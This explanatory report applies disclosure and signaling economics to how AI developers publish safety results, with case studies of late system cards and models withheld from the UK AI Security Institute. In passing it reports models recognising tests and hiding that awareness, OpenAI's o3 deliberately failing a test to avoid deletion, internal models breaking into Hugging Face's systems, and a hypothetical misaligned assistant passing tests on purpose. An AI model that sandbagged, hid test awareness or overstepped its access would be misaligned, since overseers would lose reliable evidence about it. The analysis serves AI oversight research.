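# AI safety disclosure when developers know more than their overseers

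## What developers know, who relies on it, and the basic model

In AI safety disclosure, companies that train advanced AI models (developers) release information about the models' risks and safeguards. Regulators, the public and the businesses that build products on a model (deployers) all have to act on what developers tell them, so they count as overseers even if they have no formal power. Most disclosure comes in system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is published with a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. A safety framework sets out the developer's own rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do about the results.

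Developers know a good deal that these documents leave out. They usually also decide which tests to run, who runs them and what to publish. Economists call a party that both knows more and sets the terms an informed principal. The theory of how to deal with such a party grew out of work in the 1970s and 1980s on markets where one side knows more than the other.

### What developers know and outsiders do not

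Developers know what data went into a model and what safety problems arose during training. Much of this stays undisclosed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Filtering the data can stop a model from learning about biological threats, for instance, but an auditor who cannot see the data cannot tell whether the developer filtered anything. Trade secrets and security are fair reasons to withhold this information, but withholding it can also hide the use of unlicensed material.

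*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they make public. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and the companies were most opaque about training data, computing power and what happens to models after release. Part of the fall may be due to the new indicators and companies added that year. But some companies did disclose less about the same items than before. AI21 Labs, for example, reported its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

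Most companies publish some test results, which makes this area look better covered, but they explain little about their methods. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a high score may only mean that the model had seen the answers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders also rarely learn the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. If a developer publishes no result for a dangerous capability, outsiders cannot tell whether it never ran the test or ran it and withheld the result.

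A released model is trained to refuse harmful requests and comes with content filters and limits on use. Developers often also keep "helpful-only" versions internally that comply with any request, which they use for research, according to Kwon and Casper (2026) in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The developer can therefore compare the model's behaviour before and after safeguards are added, while a customer sees only the finished product. Outside testers have sometimes had access to helpful-only versions, but they have mostly queried models through an external interface before release, as described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

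Leading companies have internal models more capable than anything the public can use, and some are never released. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators have no reliable way of finding out which internal models exist. Models on the market lead to complaints, press coverage and independent research regardless of what the developer wants, but internal models don't, even if they can change the company's code or start new training runs.

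The last items on the list of what developers know about are incidents and usage logs. Logs are the main evidence of how a system behaves in practice, and the developer holds them. After OpenAI's internal models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, OpenAI let evaluators in, but even they could not query the model involved. Handing over records would close only part of the gap. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) counts seven sources of the developers' advantage, and two of them, expertise and infrastructure, cannot be handed over as documents.

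### What overseers decide with it

A regulator has to decide whether to allow a release, when to investigate and what rules to write next. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that rules written too early may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting for evidence may leave society exposed. Test results from before safeguards are added are valuable to a regulator because safeguards can fail. Internal models matter too, since they face no check from the market.

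A deployer decides only whether to build on a model, which tasks to use it for, and how much protection to add. It can screen inputs for signs of attack, filter outputs, restrict what the system can access, or require a person to approve each consequential step. These protections all cost money or slow the system down, so the deployer wants to know which failures remain in the finished product. A hospital choosing a chatbot has little interest in an unreleased research model, though such a model may be the main concern of a regulator worried about losing control of AI.

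Members of the public decide whether to use the products and what to ask of their politicians. Brundage and colleagues also name investors and insurers, who must price risks they cannot inspect. An incident history could help an insurer, and a plain statement of what the model gets wrong could help a user.

### The basic game

Economists study situations like this with a signaling game, a model in which an informed player acts and an uninformed one responds. Universidad Carlos III de Madrid's *Signaling Games*, a set of lecture notes, lays it out in four stages. With a developer and an overseer in the two roles, they run:

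1. A chance move, which game theorists call "nature", fixes the developer's type. The type is whatever the developer privately knows that matters to the overseer, in the simplest case whether its model is safe.
2. The developer observes its type and acts. It might publish a result, say nothing or propose a testing plan.
3. The overseer sees the action but not the type, revises its beliefs and decides.
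4. Both receive their payoffs, which can depend on the type, the action and the decision.

Suppose the overseer is a deployer that gains 1 from adopting a safe model, loses 2 from adopting an unsafe one, and gets 0 from declining. If p is the probability that the model is safe, adopting has a higher expected value than declining when p − 2(1 − p) > 0, which is when p is above two thirds. The developer wants the deployer to adopt the model whether or not it is safe.

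Let the overseer's prior, its probability before it sees anything, be one half. Suppose also that a developer with a safe model publishes a clean test log with probability 0.9, and a developer with an unsafe model does so with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability after the overseer has seen what the developer did:

P(safe, given a published log) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

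P(safe, given silence) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125

The deployer adopts after seeing a log and declines after silence. The developer publishes a log 60% of the time and stays silent 40% of the time, so the deployer's average probability after the developer's choice is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, the same as before it. This average always equals the starting probability when an overseer reasons correctly, so the overseer cannot expect to become more confident.

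A developer with an unsafe model publishes only three times in ten, even though publishing wins it the customer. If the log is verifiable information, meaning evidence that a developer can withhold but cannot fake, then 0.3 may be the share of unsafe models that pass the test by luck, and 0.9 the share of safe ones that pass. Strictly, the type then includes whether the developer holds a clean log. If the log were replaced with the sentence "our model is safe", it would be cheap talk, a claim that takes no effort to make and that nobody can check. Every developer would say it, so both probabilities would rise to 1, the posterior would fall back to one half, and the deployer would decline.

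When all types act alike, they pool, and the overseer learns nothing from the action. They separate when they act differently, so that the action reveals the type, as with a test that every safe model passed and every unsafe one failed. The log in the example lies somewhere in between. Each outcome can be an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies and beliefs such that nobody gains by acting differently and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The rule does not apply to actions that have zero probability in equilibrium. If all developers publish a system card in equilibrium, for example, applying the rule to one that unexpectedly does not would mean dividing zero by zero, so the overseer's belief about that developer has to be determined some other way.

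*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can convey some information when a better-informed sender's interests partly match the receiver's, but the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies. Risk ratings in words are similarly coarse. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. That rating is more than cheap talk because a longer risk report supports it, but a reader who sees only the rating learns only a range.

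### How well developers know their own models

Anthropic said it made the change because it had become more uncertain after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The basic game leaves out this uncertainty by assuming that the developer observes its type perfectly. In practice, a developer has only evidence about its model, and that evidence can be misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in real use. One study it cites found that models trained to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores hardly changed.

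Models can also recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently under test, the results are a poor guide to its behaviour in use, so *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure this awareness. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would face deletion. OpenAI's o3 worked out the correct answers, then submitted answers that earned a failing score. O'Brien also reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Reading a model's written reasoning would therefore catch little of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research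 Priorities* (2026) records that Apollo Research, an outside tester, concluded that its own tests of Claude 4.6 could not give reliable evidence of alignment.

The difficulty persists in later models. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness were "significant, and not always verbalized". OpenAI warns in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

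In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a coding assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned and passes 1,000 tests. If a misaligned assistant would insert bad code into a random 1% of tasks, it would pass every test with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰. By Bayes' rule, the odds of misalignment then fall from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But this calculation assumes that the assistant acts the same way in tests as in use. A misaligned assistant that could tell the two apart would deliberately pass all 1,000 tests, just as an aligned one would, and the odds would stay even. This is pooling again, with the model in the developer's place and the developer in the overseer's.

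It seems best to define the developer's type as its private evidence about its model, and to treat the truth about the model as a further unknown. An overseer can learn from disclosure at most what the developer knows. An honest developer can still be wrong, and a developer can stay ignorant by not running a test.

### Who writes the rules

In the usual theory of regulation, the uninformed side moves first. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, asked how a regulator should treat a firm when only the firm knows its costs. Their regulator announces a schedule of prices and subsidies that depends on the cost the firm reports, and designs it to raise expected social welfare even though the firm may misstate its costs. Guo and Shmaya (2025) still call this the classic problem of monopoly regulation. Economists call the regulator, which proposes the terms, the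 principal, and the firm, which responds to them, the agent. They call it screening when the uninformed side offers terms in order to sort the informed. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in their survey *Signalling*, treat screening separately from games in which the informed side moves first.

AI developers often decide for themselves when outsiders test their models. In the main safety frameworks, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they will use external evaluators "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it will use them "when available and feasible". Outside testers usually work under a one-off contract whose terms the public seldom sees, and Brundage and colleagues note that the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. California's SB 53 also relies on developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence,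 and gives government bodies the power to verify it.

A mechanism is a set of proposed rules, such as a testing plan and a commitment about which results the developer will publish. *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment* (2022) defines the informed-principal problem as the one that arises when a player with private information proposes the mechanism. *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (Myerson, 1983) identified the dilemma this player faces. Suppose a developer knows that its model misbehaves on long autonomous tasks. It would prefer a testing plan with only short tasks. But if only developers with that problem propose such plans, the proposal reveals the problem. To hide it, the developer has to propose what a developer with a sound model would propose, and that plan may well include the long tasks.

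A developer that settles its plan ex ante, before it learns its type, cannot reveal its type through that plan. If it chooses the plan at the interim stage, once it knows its type, every clause may reflect what it knows. *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal, II* (Maskin and Tirole, 1992) studies what economists call common values, where the principal's private information directly affects the other party's payoff. AI safety is such a case, since a deployer that accepts an easy testing plan for an unsafe model bears some of the harm.

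The reversal is only partial, because a deployer can buy from someone else and a legislature with enough votes can take over the drafting. But as long as the developer drafts, its offer is also evidence of what it knows.

### Silence, selection, terms and costly acts

An overseer may have to interpret four things, each of which calls for its own reasoning. One is silence, as when a system card has no section on some risk and the overseer must judge how bad the missing result is likely to be. In the simplest models, the overseer treats silence as such a bad sign that every type of developer except the worst discloses. This reasoning, known as unraveling, depends on assumptions that AI developers may not satisfy.

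Selective disclosure, which means publishing true results chosen from a larger private set, poses a different problem. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has the lowest lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the buyer doesn't know which other charts the salesman could have brought. An overseer reading a page of good benchmark scores is in much the same position.

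When a developer proposes terms, such as a testing plan, there may be no results yet. The overseer has to consider which types of developer would have offered that plan, and decide whether to accept it, bargain or refuse.

The remaining case is costly acts, such as delaying a release or letting outsiders work in the developer's offices with the access of an employee. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company is "unilaterally committing" to evaluators of that kind. The promise is fairly close to cheap talk until they arrive. Their presence could then be more informative, provided that it hurts a developer with something to hide more than it hurts one without.

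## How to read a developer's silence

A developer that publishes nothing about a risk may have a bad result, no result, or a good result that it has other reasons to keep private. Economists have studied this problem since the late 1970s, mostly with sellers who know the quality of their goods. Their best-known result, called unraveling, is that under certain conditions every seller discloses except those with the worst goods. How much an overseer can infer from a developer's silence depends on which of those conditions hold.

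### The unraveling argument

Suppose a developer's model has a safety grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each grade equally likely. The developer knows the grade and has a test log that proves it. It can publish the log for free or stay silent. A deployer then pays a price equal to the grade it expects, so the developer wants that expectation to be as high as possible.

If nobody published, the deployer would value a silent developer at the average of the five grades, which is 3. A developer with grade 4 or 5 would then earn more by publishing. Once those developers publish, a silent developer must have grade 1, 2 or 3, and the deployer values silence at 2. A developer with grade 3 now earns more by publishing, which leaves grades 1 and 2 and lowers the value of silence to 1.5. A developer with grade 2 then publishes too. Only a developer with grade 1 stays silent, so the deployer values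 silence at 1.

Nobody has to go through these rounds in practice, because no other outcome is an equilibrium. If developers with two or more different grades stayed silent, the deployer would value silence at the average of those grades. A developer with the highest of them would be above that average and would gain by publishing. Any developers who stay silent must therefore all have the same grade. That grade must be 1, because if it were 3, for example, silence would be worth 3 and a developer with grade 1 would switch to it.

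A developer with grade 1 earns 1 whether it publishes or stays silent, so it may publish too. If it always does, no developer is silent in equilibrium, and Bayes' rule does not determine what the deployer should infer from silence. The equilibrium then holds only if the deployer would take an unexpected silence as a sign of grade 1.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, credit this argument to several papers, including Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981). It needs all of the following:

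- The developer has the evidence, and the overseer knows that it does.
- The evidence is verifiable.
- Publishing costs nothing, and nobody forbids it.
- The developer always wants the overseer to think its model is safer.
- The overseer notices the silence, knows that the developer chose it, and draws the right conclusion.

This reasoning does not require precise disclosure. In Milgrom's version, the seller may report a range, and a sceptical buyer treats it like silence, by assuming the worst. If a developer says only that its model has "grade 3 or better", the deployer should assume 3, since a developer with a 4 could have said so.

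The argument requires verifiable evidence, because without it a developer could announce any grade, whatever its true one. The other conditions can fail to varying degrees. To work out how much silence each failure allows, we can replace the five grades with a safety level x that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, and if all the conditions hold, every developer above 0 publishes.

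### When publishing has a cost

Verrecchia (1983) added a fixed cost of disclosure. For an AI developer, this cost could be the work of making a test log checkable or the value of what competitors learn from it.

Call the cost c. A developer at level x now gets x − c by publishing. Suppose that everyone below some cutoff t stays silent. Their average is t/2, so that is how the overseer values silence. A developer exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two options:

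t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

If publishing costs 0.1, the bottom fifth of developers stay silent and the overseer values silence at 0.1. If it costs 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

An overseer can use this to check a developer's claim that its results are excellent but that publishing them would give away trade secrets. If the secrets are worth about a tenth of the gap between the worst model and the best, a developer with excellent results would publish them anyway, so one that stays silent is in the bottom fifth. The claim is believable only if the secrets are very valuable.

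### When there may be nothing to publish

Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) dropped a different condition. In their models, a developer has evidence only with probability L, and a developer without evidence cannot prove that it has none. A developer with a bad result can therefore stay silent and look like one with no result.

Again let t be the cutoff below which developers with evidence stay silent. Two groups are now silent. A share 1 − L of all developers have no evidence, and their average safety is 1/2. A share L × t have evidence below the cutoff, and their average is t/2. The overseer values silence at the average over both groups:

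value of silence = [(1 − L)/2 + L t²/2] / [(1 − L) + L t]

Publishing is free here, so a developer at the cutoff is indifferent when t equals the value of silence. Setting them equal and multiplying out gives

L t² + 2(1 − L) t − (1 − L) = 0

Write s for the square root of 1 − L, so that L = 1 − s². The positive solution is then

t = (s − s²) / (1 − s²) = s / (1 + s)

If L = 0.75, then s = 0.5 and t = 1/3. A quarter of all developers are silent because they have nothing to report, and another quarter (0.75 × 1/3) because they have something bad. The first group averages 1/2 and the second 1/6, so the overseer values silence at the midpoint, 1/3, which equals t as it should.

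The share of developers who are silent is (1 − L) + L t, which simplifies to s. The share of silent developers who have no evidence is (1 − L)/s, which also equals s.

| Chance that a developer holds evidence (L) | Cutoff below which developers with evidence stay silent | Share of silent developers with nothing to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.96 | 0.17 | 20% |
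| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% |

The cutoff falls slowly. Even when only one developer in a hundred lacks evidence, the worst 9% of the rest can stay silent and pass as lacking it too, and this 9% makes up nine tenths of all silent developers. An overseer who wants full disclosure therefore has to get L very close to 1.

In the example, this hurts developers that truly have no results. When L is 0.75, they are worth 1/2 on average, but the overseer values them at 1/3.

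### One model for both

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat these obstacles as a single disclosure cost that the informed party knows and the other side can only guess at. If the cost is always zero, the result is full unravelling, in which every developer publishes. If it is always c, the result is Verrecchia's. If it is zero with probability L and infinite otherwise, the result is that of Dye and of Jung and Kwon, since having no evidence has the same effect as facing an infinite cost of showing it. In every case the developer publishes if its safety level minus its cost is at least the value of silence, which is the average safety of the developers that stay silent.

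Several obstacles can apply at once. Suppose a quarter of developers have no evidence and publishing would cost the rest 0.1. With only the cost, developers below 0.20 would stay silent. With only the missing evidence, developers who have evidence would stay silent if they were below 0.33. With both, they stay silent below 0.44, and the overseer values a silent developer at 0.34.

Bertomeu and colleagues also show that full disclosure can survive even when disclosure is costly, contrary to the common belief that any cost leads to some silence. It can survive if the cost never exceeds the value of the worst type. It can also survive when extremely bad outcomes are fairly likely, because an overseer then fears silence so much that everyone discloses despite the cost. In one example with such a distribution, no equilibrium with partial silence exists at any fixed cost below 1. If this carries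 over to AI, an overseer should be more suspicious of silence about a possible catastrophe than of silence about, say, how often a chatbot gets dates wrong.

The same facts can also support several readings of silence. In another of their examples, the cost of disclosure is fixed at 3 and there are three equilibria, in which the market values silent firms at about 2.9, 3.7 and 5.8. Each valuation proves correct because it affects which firms stay silent. A low valuation leads better firms to disclose, so the firms that remain silent are worse, and a higher one leads more of the better firms to stay silent. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the equilibrium with the highest valuation is the most plausible, since silent firms would all prefer it. A regulator would prefer the lowest, and might move deployers towards it by announcing how it will treat missing results.

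They then apply the model to 19,060 yearly observations of whether companies forecast their own earnings. If the cost of disclosing were fixed, or if companies either had evidence or had none, no company would publish a forecast below the cutoff, but many do publish bad forecasts. The estimates therefore imply that costs vary widely, and that in about a third of cases the cost would be negative, meaning the company gained from disclosing regardless of the news. Silence lowered the market's expectation by only 0.11 standard deviations. When companies have many different reasons for staying silent, an outsider learns little from any one company's silence.

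"Cost" in this wide sense includes several motives relevant to AI. Jin and colleagues list some from earlier work. A firm may withhold good news because sharing it would make later silence about bad news harder to explain. A developer that publishes a biology test with every model faces this problem the first time it wants to leave one out. A drug company may stay silent about possible health risks for fear of lawsuits. Sellers may also avoid collecting data so that nobody can ask for it, which matters for designing disclosure rules.

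A developer can have an honest reason for silence that still suggests its model is less safe. For example, it might withhold the details of a biology test because they would help someone build a weapon. The more dangerous the model, the more the details would help, so the reason to withhold them is strongest for the least safe models. Even an overseer that fully accepts this reason should therefore lower its estimate of the model's safety.

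A developer also may not always want to look safe, because it has more than one audience. Evidence that a model can break into computer networks worries a regulator, but it may impress an investor or a customer in the security business. OpenAI itself rates its Astra model's cybersecurity capability as "critical". When dangerous capabilities are also selling points, an overseer can't assume that a developer will hide alarming results, and silence about capabilities is weaker evidence than silence about failed safeguards.

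### How people read silence

All of these models assume that the overseer reasons correctly. Suppose instead that a share n of overseers are naive and value a silent developer at 0.5, as if silence meant nothing, while the rest value it correctly at t/2. If the developer cares about the average of these valuations, the cutoff satisfies

t = n/2 + (1 − n) t/2, which gives t = n / (1 + n)

When half of overseers are naive, the bottom third of developers stay silent. These developers are worth 1/6 on average, but the naive overseers value them at three times that. The same third stays silent when a quarter of developers have no evidence, but in that case overseers are right on average.

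Jin, Luca and Martin tested how 324 people played the five-grade game in a Harvard Business School laboratory (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). The figures here come from the 2018 revision of their working paper. In each of 45 rounds, the computer paired subjects anonymously and showed one of them, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number truthfully or skip. The other subject, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Everyone knew that all five numbers were equally likely and that a blank screen meant the sender had chosen to skip.

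Senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s more than 80% of the time. They reported 2s only 44.5% of the time, though the theory predicts 100%. They reported 1s 11% of the time. When senders skipped, receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.25 on average. Under full unraveling, the right guess would have been 1. Because many senders with a 2 had skipped, the right guess was higher, but receivers still guessed too high. In a version with ten numbers, the average unreported number was 2.6 and the average guess was 3.4.

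Senders understood this. When asked what receivers would guess after a skip, their estimates were close, and over 85% of their decisions were consistent with those estimates. Skipping with a 2 was profitable. Receivers underestimated how often senders reported 2s and 3s, so they thought skipped numbers were middling more often than they were. Many subjects played both roles, so the same person could be shrewd about withholding as a sender and still be trusting as a receiver when a sender withheld. Multiplying the payoffs by ten did not reduce the receivers' losses.

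Jin and colleagues fitted a model to each receiver's guesses and found that most receivers were close to either fully naive about silence or not naive at all. This gives some support to the simple split above between naive and careful overseers. The estimates for the whole group are imprecise, though. With fixed roles and no feedback, the weight on naive beliefs could be anywhere from 4% to 59%.

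Feedback helped. Subjects who learned the secret number after every round guessed 1.9 on average after a skip, and by the last 15 rounds they had almost stopped guessing too high. Senders in that group then disclosed more. Among subjects who got no feedback and always played the same role, guesses did not improve significantly over 45 rounds. Showing people totals for the whole session, instead of the result of each guess, worked much more slowly.

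The subjects were mostly students playing for about $27 each, and a government testing body is likely to be more suspicious than they were. Earlier experiments also had more favourable results. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) found that both prices and disclosure did unravel when several buyers bid against each other for an asset of unknown quality. But the public and many deployers are like the receivers who got no feedback. A business that adopts a model with no published result on some failure may not see that failure for years, or may never trace it to the model.

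Evidence from real markets supports the same conclusion. Jin and colleagues cite Bederson and others (2018), who found that many restaurants did not post their hygiene grades unless they had to, even though posting a grade is cheap and anyone can check it. Mathios (2000) found that many grocery products carried no nutritional information until the law required it. These cases show that disclosure is often incomplete, but they don't show why. Diners may have been too trusting, or some restaurants may have had other reasons for not posting. A study of films provides better evidence about the cause. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that studios tended to withhold their weaker films from critics before release, and that audiences did not fully infer that an unreviewed film was likely to be worse.

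### Missing and late system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already done safety testing. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

If testing was complete, as Google's explanation suggests, a lack of evidence does not explain its silence, and L in the model above is close to 1. The remaining innocent explanation is that publishing early had drawbacks. Writing up results takes staff time, but a three-week delay saves little of it because someone has to write the card anyway. A rushed card might also contain mistakes, but a short summary of the main results would have avoided most of that risk.

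If Google had instead said that its tests were unfinished, it would have had a better excuse for the missing card, because the overseer could not have blamed it for hiding results. But the release would have been harder to excuse, because the overseer would have known that Google released the model before it had those results.

OpenAI gave a different kind of reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1. It said, in effect, that a card would have contained nothing alarming because the model was no more capable than others already on the market. This may well be true, and outsiders can partly check it by comparing the model's performance with that of its predecessors. But that comparison covers only capabilities, and a model can be less capable than the best available and still have weaker safeguards. OpenAI could have made the same statement whether or not GPT-4.1's safeguards were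 weaker, so the statement is not evidence about them.

A developer's silence becomes stronger evidence the longer its card is late. On release day, an overseer might put the chance that the developer has results it could publish at 50%. That chance might be 75% after a month and 96% after three months. If the overseer treats each date as a separate case, the table above gives silence a value of 0.41 on release day, 0.33 after a month and 0.17 after three months. This is a simplification, because a developer can also plan its timing and may hold back a bad result until most customers have signed up. A deployer that has to choose on release day can't use a card that arrives later, so for that deployer a late card is the same as a missing one.

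Gaps inside a card raise the same questions, but an overseer can often compare the card with what the developer published before or what its competitors publish. If a developer reported on a risk for its last model but not for the next, it knows how to run the test and was once willing to publish the result. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped reporting its training compute and energy use. The reason for such a change may be the result, the burden of publishing or a company policy. If several competitors publish the same test, it is also harder to believe that publishing is burdensome. Neither comparison is possible for a new kind of test that nobody has published, so an overseer should be slower to draw conclusions from its absence.

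### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms (AWS, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 was open to all customers. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which kept its full abilities in cybersecurity and biology. The company did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that had tested its earlier models before release. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) relayed the news from the Financial Times and noted that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Similar organisations in the United States did get access, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

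Anthropic came closest to giving a reason in its launch announcement, where it said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, at home and abroad, "as quickly as possible". The statement is about access in general and does not mention the institute. When Politico later asked about the matter, Anthropic declined to comment.

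On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) adds in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The request reportedly also covered Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier, as Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

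The freedom to disclose is the most doubtful of the conditions that unraveling depends on. The US government had been controlling access to these models for months. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June, said the company had restored the earlier Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with government approval and was still coordinating on access for others. In August, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cited a CNBC report that the companies' lists of partners now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. A company that has just been through an export ban may not feel free to refuse a government request, even if it isn't legally binding.

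If a government bars all developers from sharing, whether or not their models are safe, a developer's failure to share is no evidence about its model. The overseer doesn't know for certain that there was a ban, but even a modest chance of one makes a large difference. Take a deployer that relies on the institute's tests and thinks a model is 90% likely to be safe. As in the basic game, it adopts a model only if that probability is above two thirds. Suppose a developer free to choose would submit a safe model for testing 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time.

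- If the developer was certainly free to choose, a missing test lowers the probability of safety from 90% to 56%, and the deployer declines.
- If there was an even chance of a government hold, it falls only to 85%, and the deployer adopts.
- The deployer changes its mind when the chance of a hold is about 7%.

These inputs are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. If developers with safe models nearly always submit to testing when they can, most untested safe models will be ones that somebody blocked from being tested. So it is worth finding out whether anyone blocked testing before drawing any conclusion about the model.

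The hold does not fully explain what happened in September. Jones reports that the institute tested OpenAI's Astra early that month, around the same week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. If the policy applied to every new frontier model, Astra should have been withheld too. The US may have finished reviewing Astra first, which would fit the reported terms. Or the request may have been narrower at that point, and Anthropic may have had some choice. The later case is easier to interpret because two competitors held back different models at the same time. An outside cause that affected both is a more natural explanation than two separate decisions to hide something.

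An untested model also differs from a withheld result, because the institute would have produced new evidence and Anthropic could not have known exactly what it would find. Its own tests could have given it some idea, and a developer that expects a bad result has more reason to avoid the test. But US testers had access, so avoiding the UK test would have been a poor way to hide a problem from everyone. The UK also lost less than the headlines suggest, since anyone could use Fable 5.1 from its release and learn something about the underlying model. Outsiders could not learn from it how much damage the underlying model could do with its cybersecurity and biology abilities intact, and those abilities mattered most to a security institute.

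On 12 October the UK government announced that the institute would keep its access to models before release. In *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Stan (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" of this but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". While the arrangement lasts, the best innocent explanation no longer applies. If either company withholds its next model from the institute and no new hold is in place, overseers will have much better grounds for suspicion than they had in September.

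### Removing the innocent explanations

Three innocent explanations for silence are common: the developer has no result, publishing would cost too much, or someone has forbidden it. An overseer can do something about each.

A developer's claim that somebody has forbidden disclosure is usually the easiest to check, because an overseer can ask whoever imposed the restriction. The UK institute could ask Anthropic to state in writing who had barred it from sharing the model, from what date and on what terms, and ask the US government to confirm the answer. It could also ask the US testers for their results. If a restriction is secret, the developer may not be free to give these details, but governments can still ask each other.

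Checking an excuse helps the developers for whom it is true. In the earlier case, a quarter of developers have no evidence and the overseer values all silent ones at 1/3. If that quarter could prove they had no evidence, the overseer would value them at 1/2. It would also know that every other silent developer was withholding evidence, so by the original argument all of those developers would have to publish, even the worst of them.

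It's hard to prove that a result does not exist. A developer can show a government order, but it cannot easily show that no file on its servers contains a biology test. The overseer can get around this by asking the developer to register its planned tests before running them. If a result is later missing, the developer either chose not to publish it or cancelled the test and has to explain why. A less demanding version is a standard form that lists each major risk, with three possible answers: published, tested but withheld, or not tested. A developer that now leaves a section out of its system card would have to state which answer applies. A false answer would carry more risk than leaving a section out, because it would be a specific lie that an employee or a later investigation could expose.

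When a developer stays silent because disclosure is costly, the overseer can try to lower the cost. A trusted auditor could read the full results in private and publish only a grade, which would keep trade secrets and hazardous details confidential. In the simple model with a fixed cost, cutting the cost from 0.1 to 0.02 reduces the share of silent developers from 20% to 4%. If a developer refuses a low-cost, confidential audit, it can no longer cite cost as the reason for its silence.

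A blank section in a 200-page card is easy to miss, so a regulator or an independent group could keep a public list of missing and late results. The experiment suggests also recording what later came to light in each case, because people learned to distrust silence when they promptly saw what it had hidden, and hardly learned when they did not. For most AI risks, the truth will come out slowly or not at all, so deployers may do better to fix a rule in advance. For example, they could use no model for sensitive work until its developer has published results on a given list of risks or has shown who prevented it from doing so.

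## How to read the results a developer chooses to publish

A developer that publishes only some of its results can produce a misleading system card even if every result in it is true. How misleading the card is depends on how many tests the developer ran, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose that a safe model passes any one test with probability 0.95 and an unsafe model with probability 0.70, and that the overseer's prior is one half. A system card reports six tests, all passed. If the developer ran only those six, Bayes' rule gives

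P(safe) = 0.95⁶ / (0.95⁶ + 0.70⁶) = 0.735 / (0.735 + 0.118) = 0.86

Now suppose the developer ran ten tests and shows six passes whenever it has at least six. A safe model almost always passes at least six of ten tests, and an unsafe one does so 85% of the time. The posterior probability that the model is safe is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.85), or 0.54. The deployer in the basic game adopts a model when it is more than two thirds likely to be safe, so it should adopt in the first case and decline in the second, even though the card is the same in both.

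| Tests the developer ran | Chance the model is safe if the card shows six passes and hides the rest | Chance the model is safe if the card shows that exactly six passed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86% | 86% |
| 7 | 74% | 51% |
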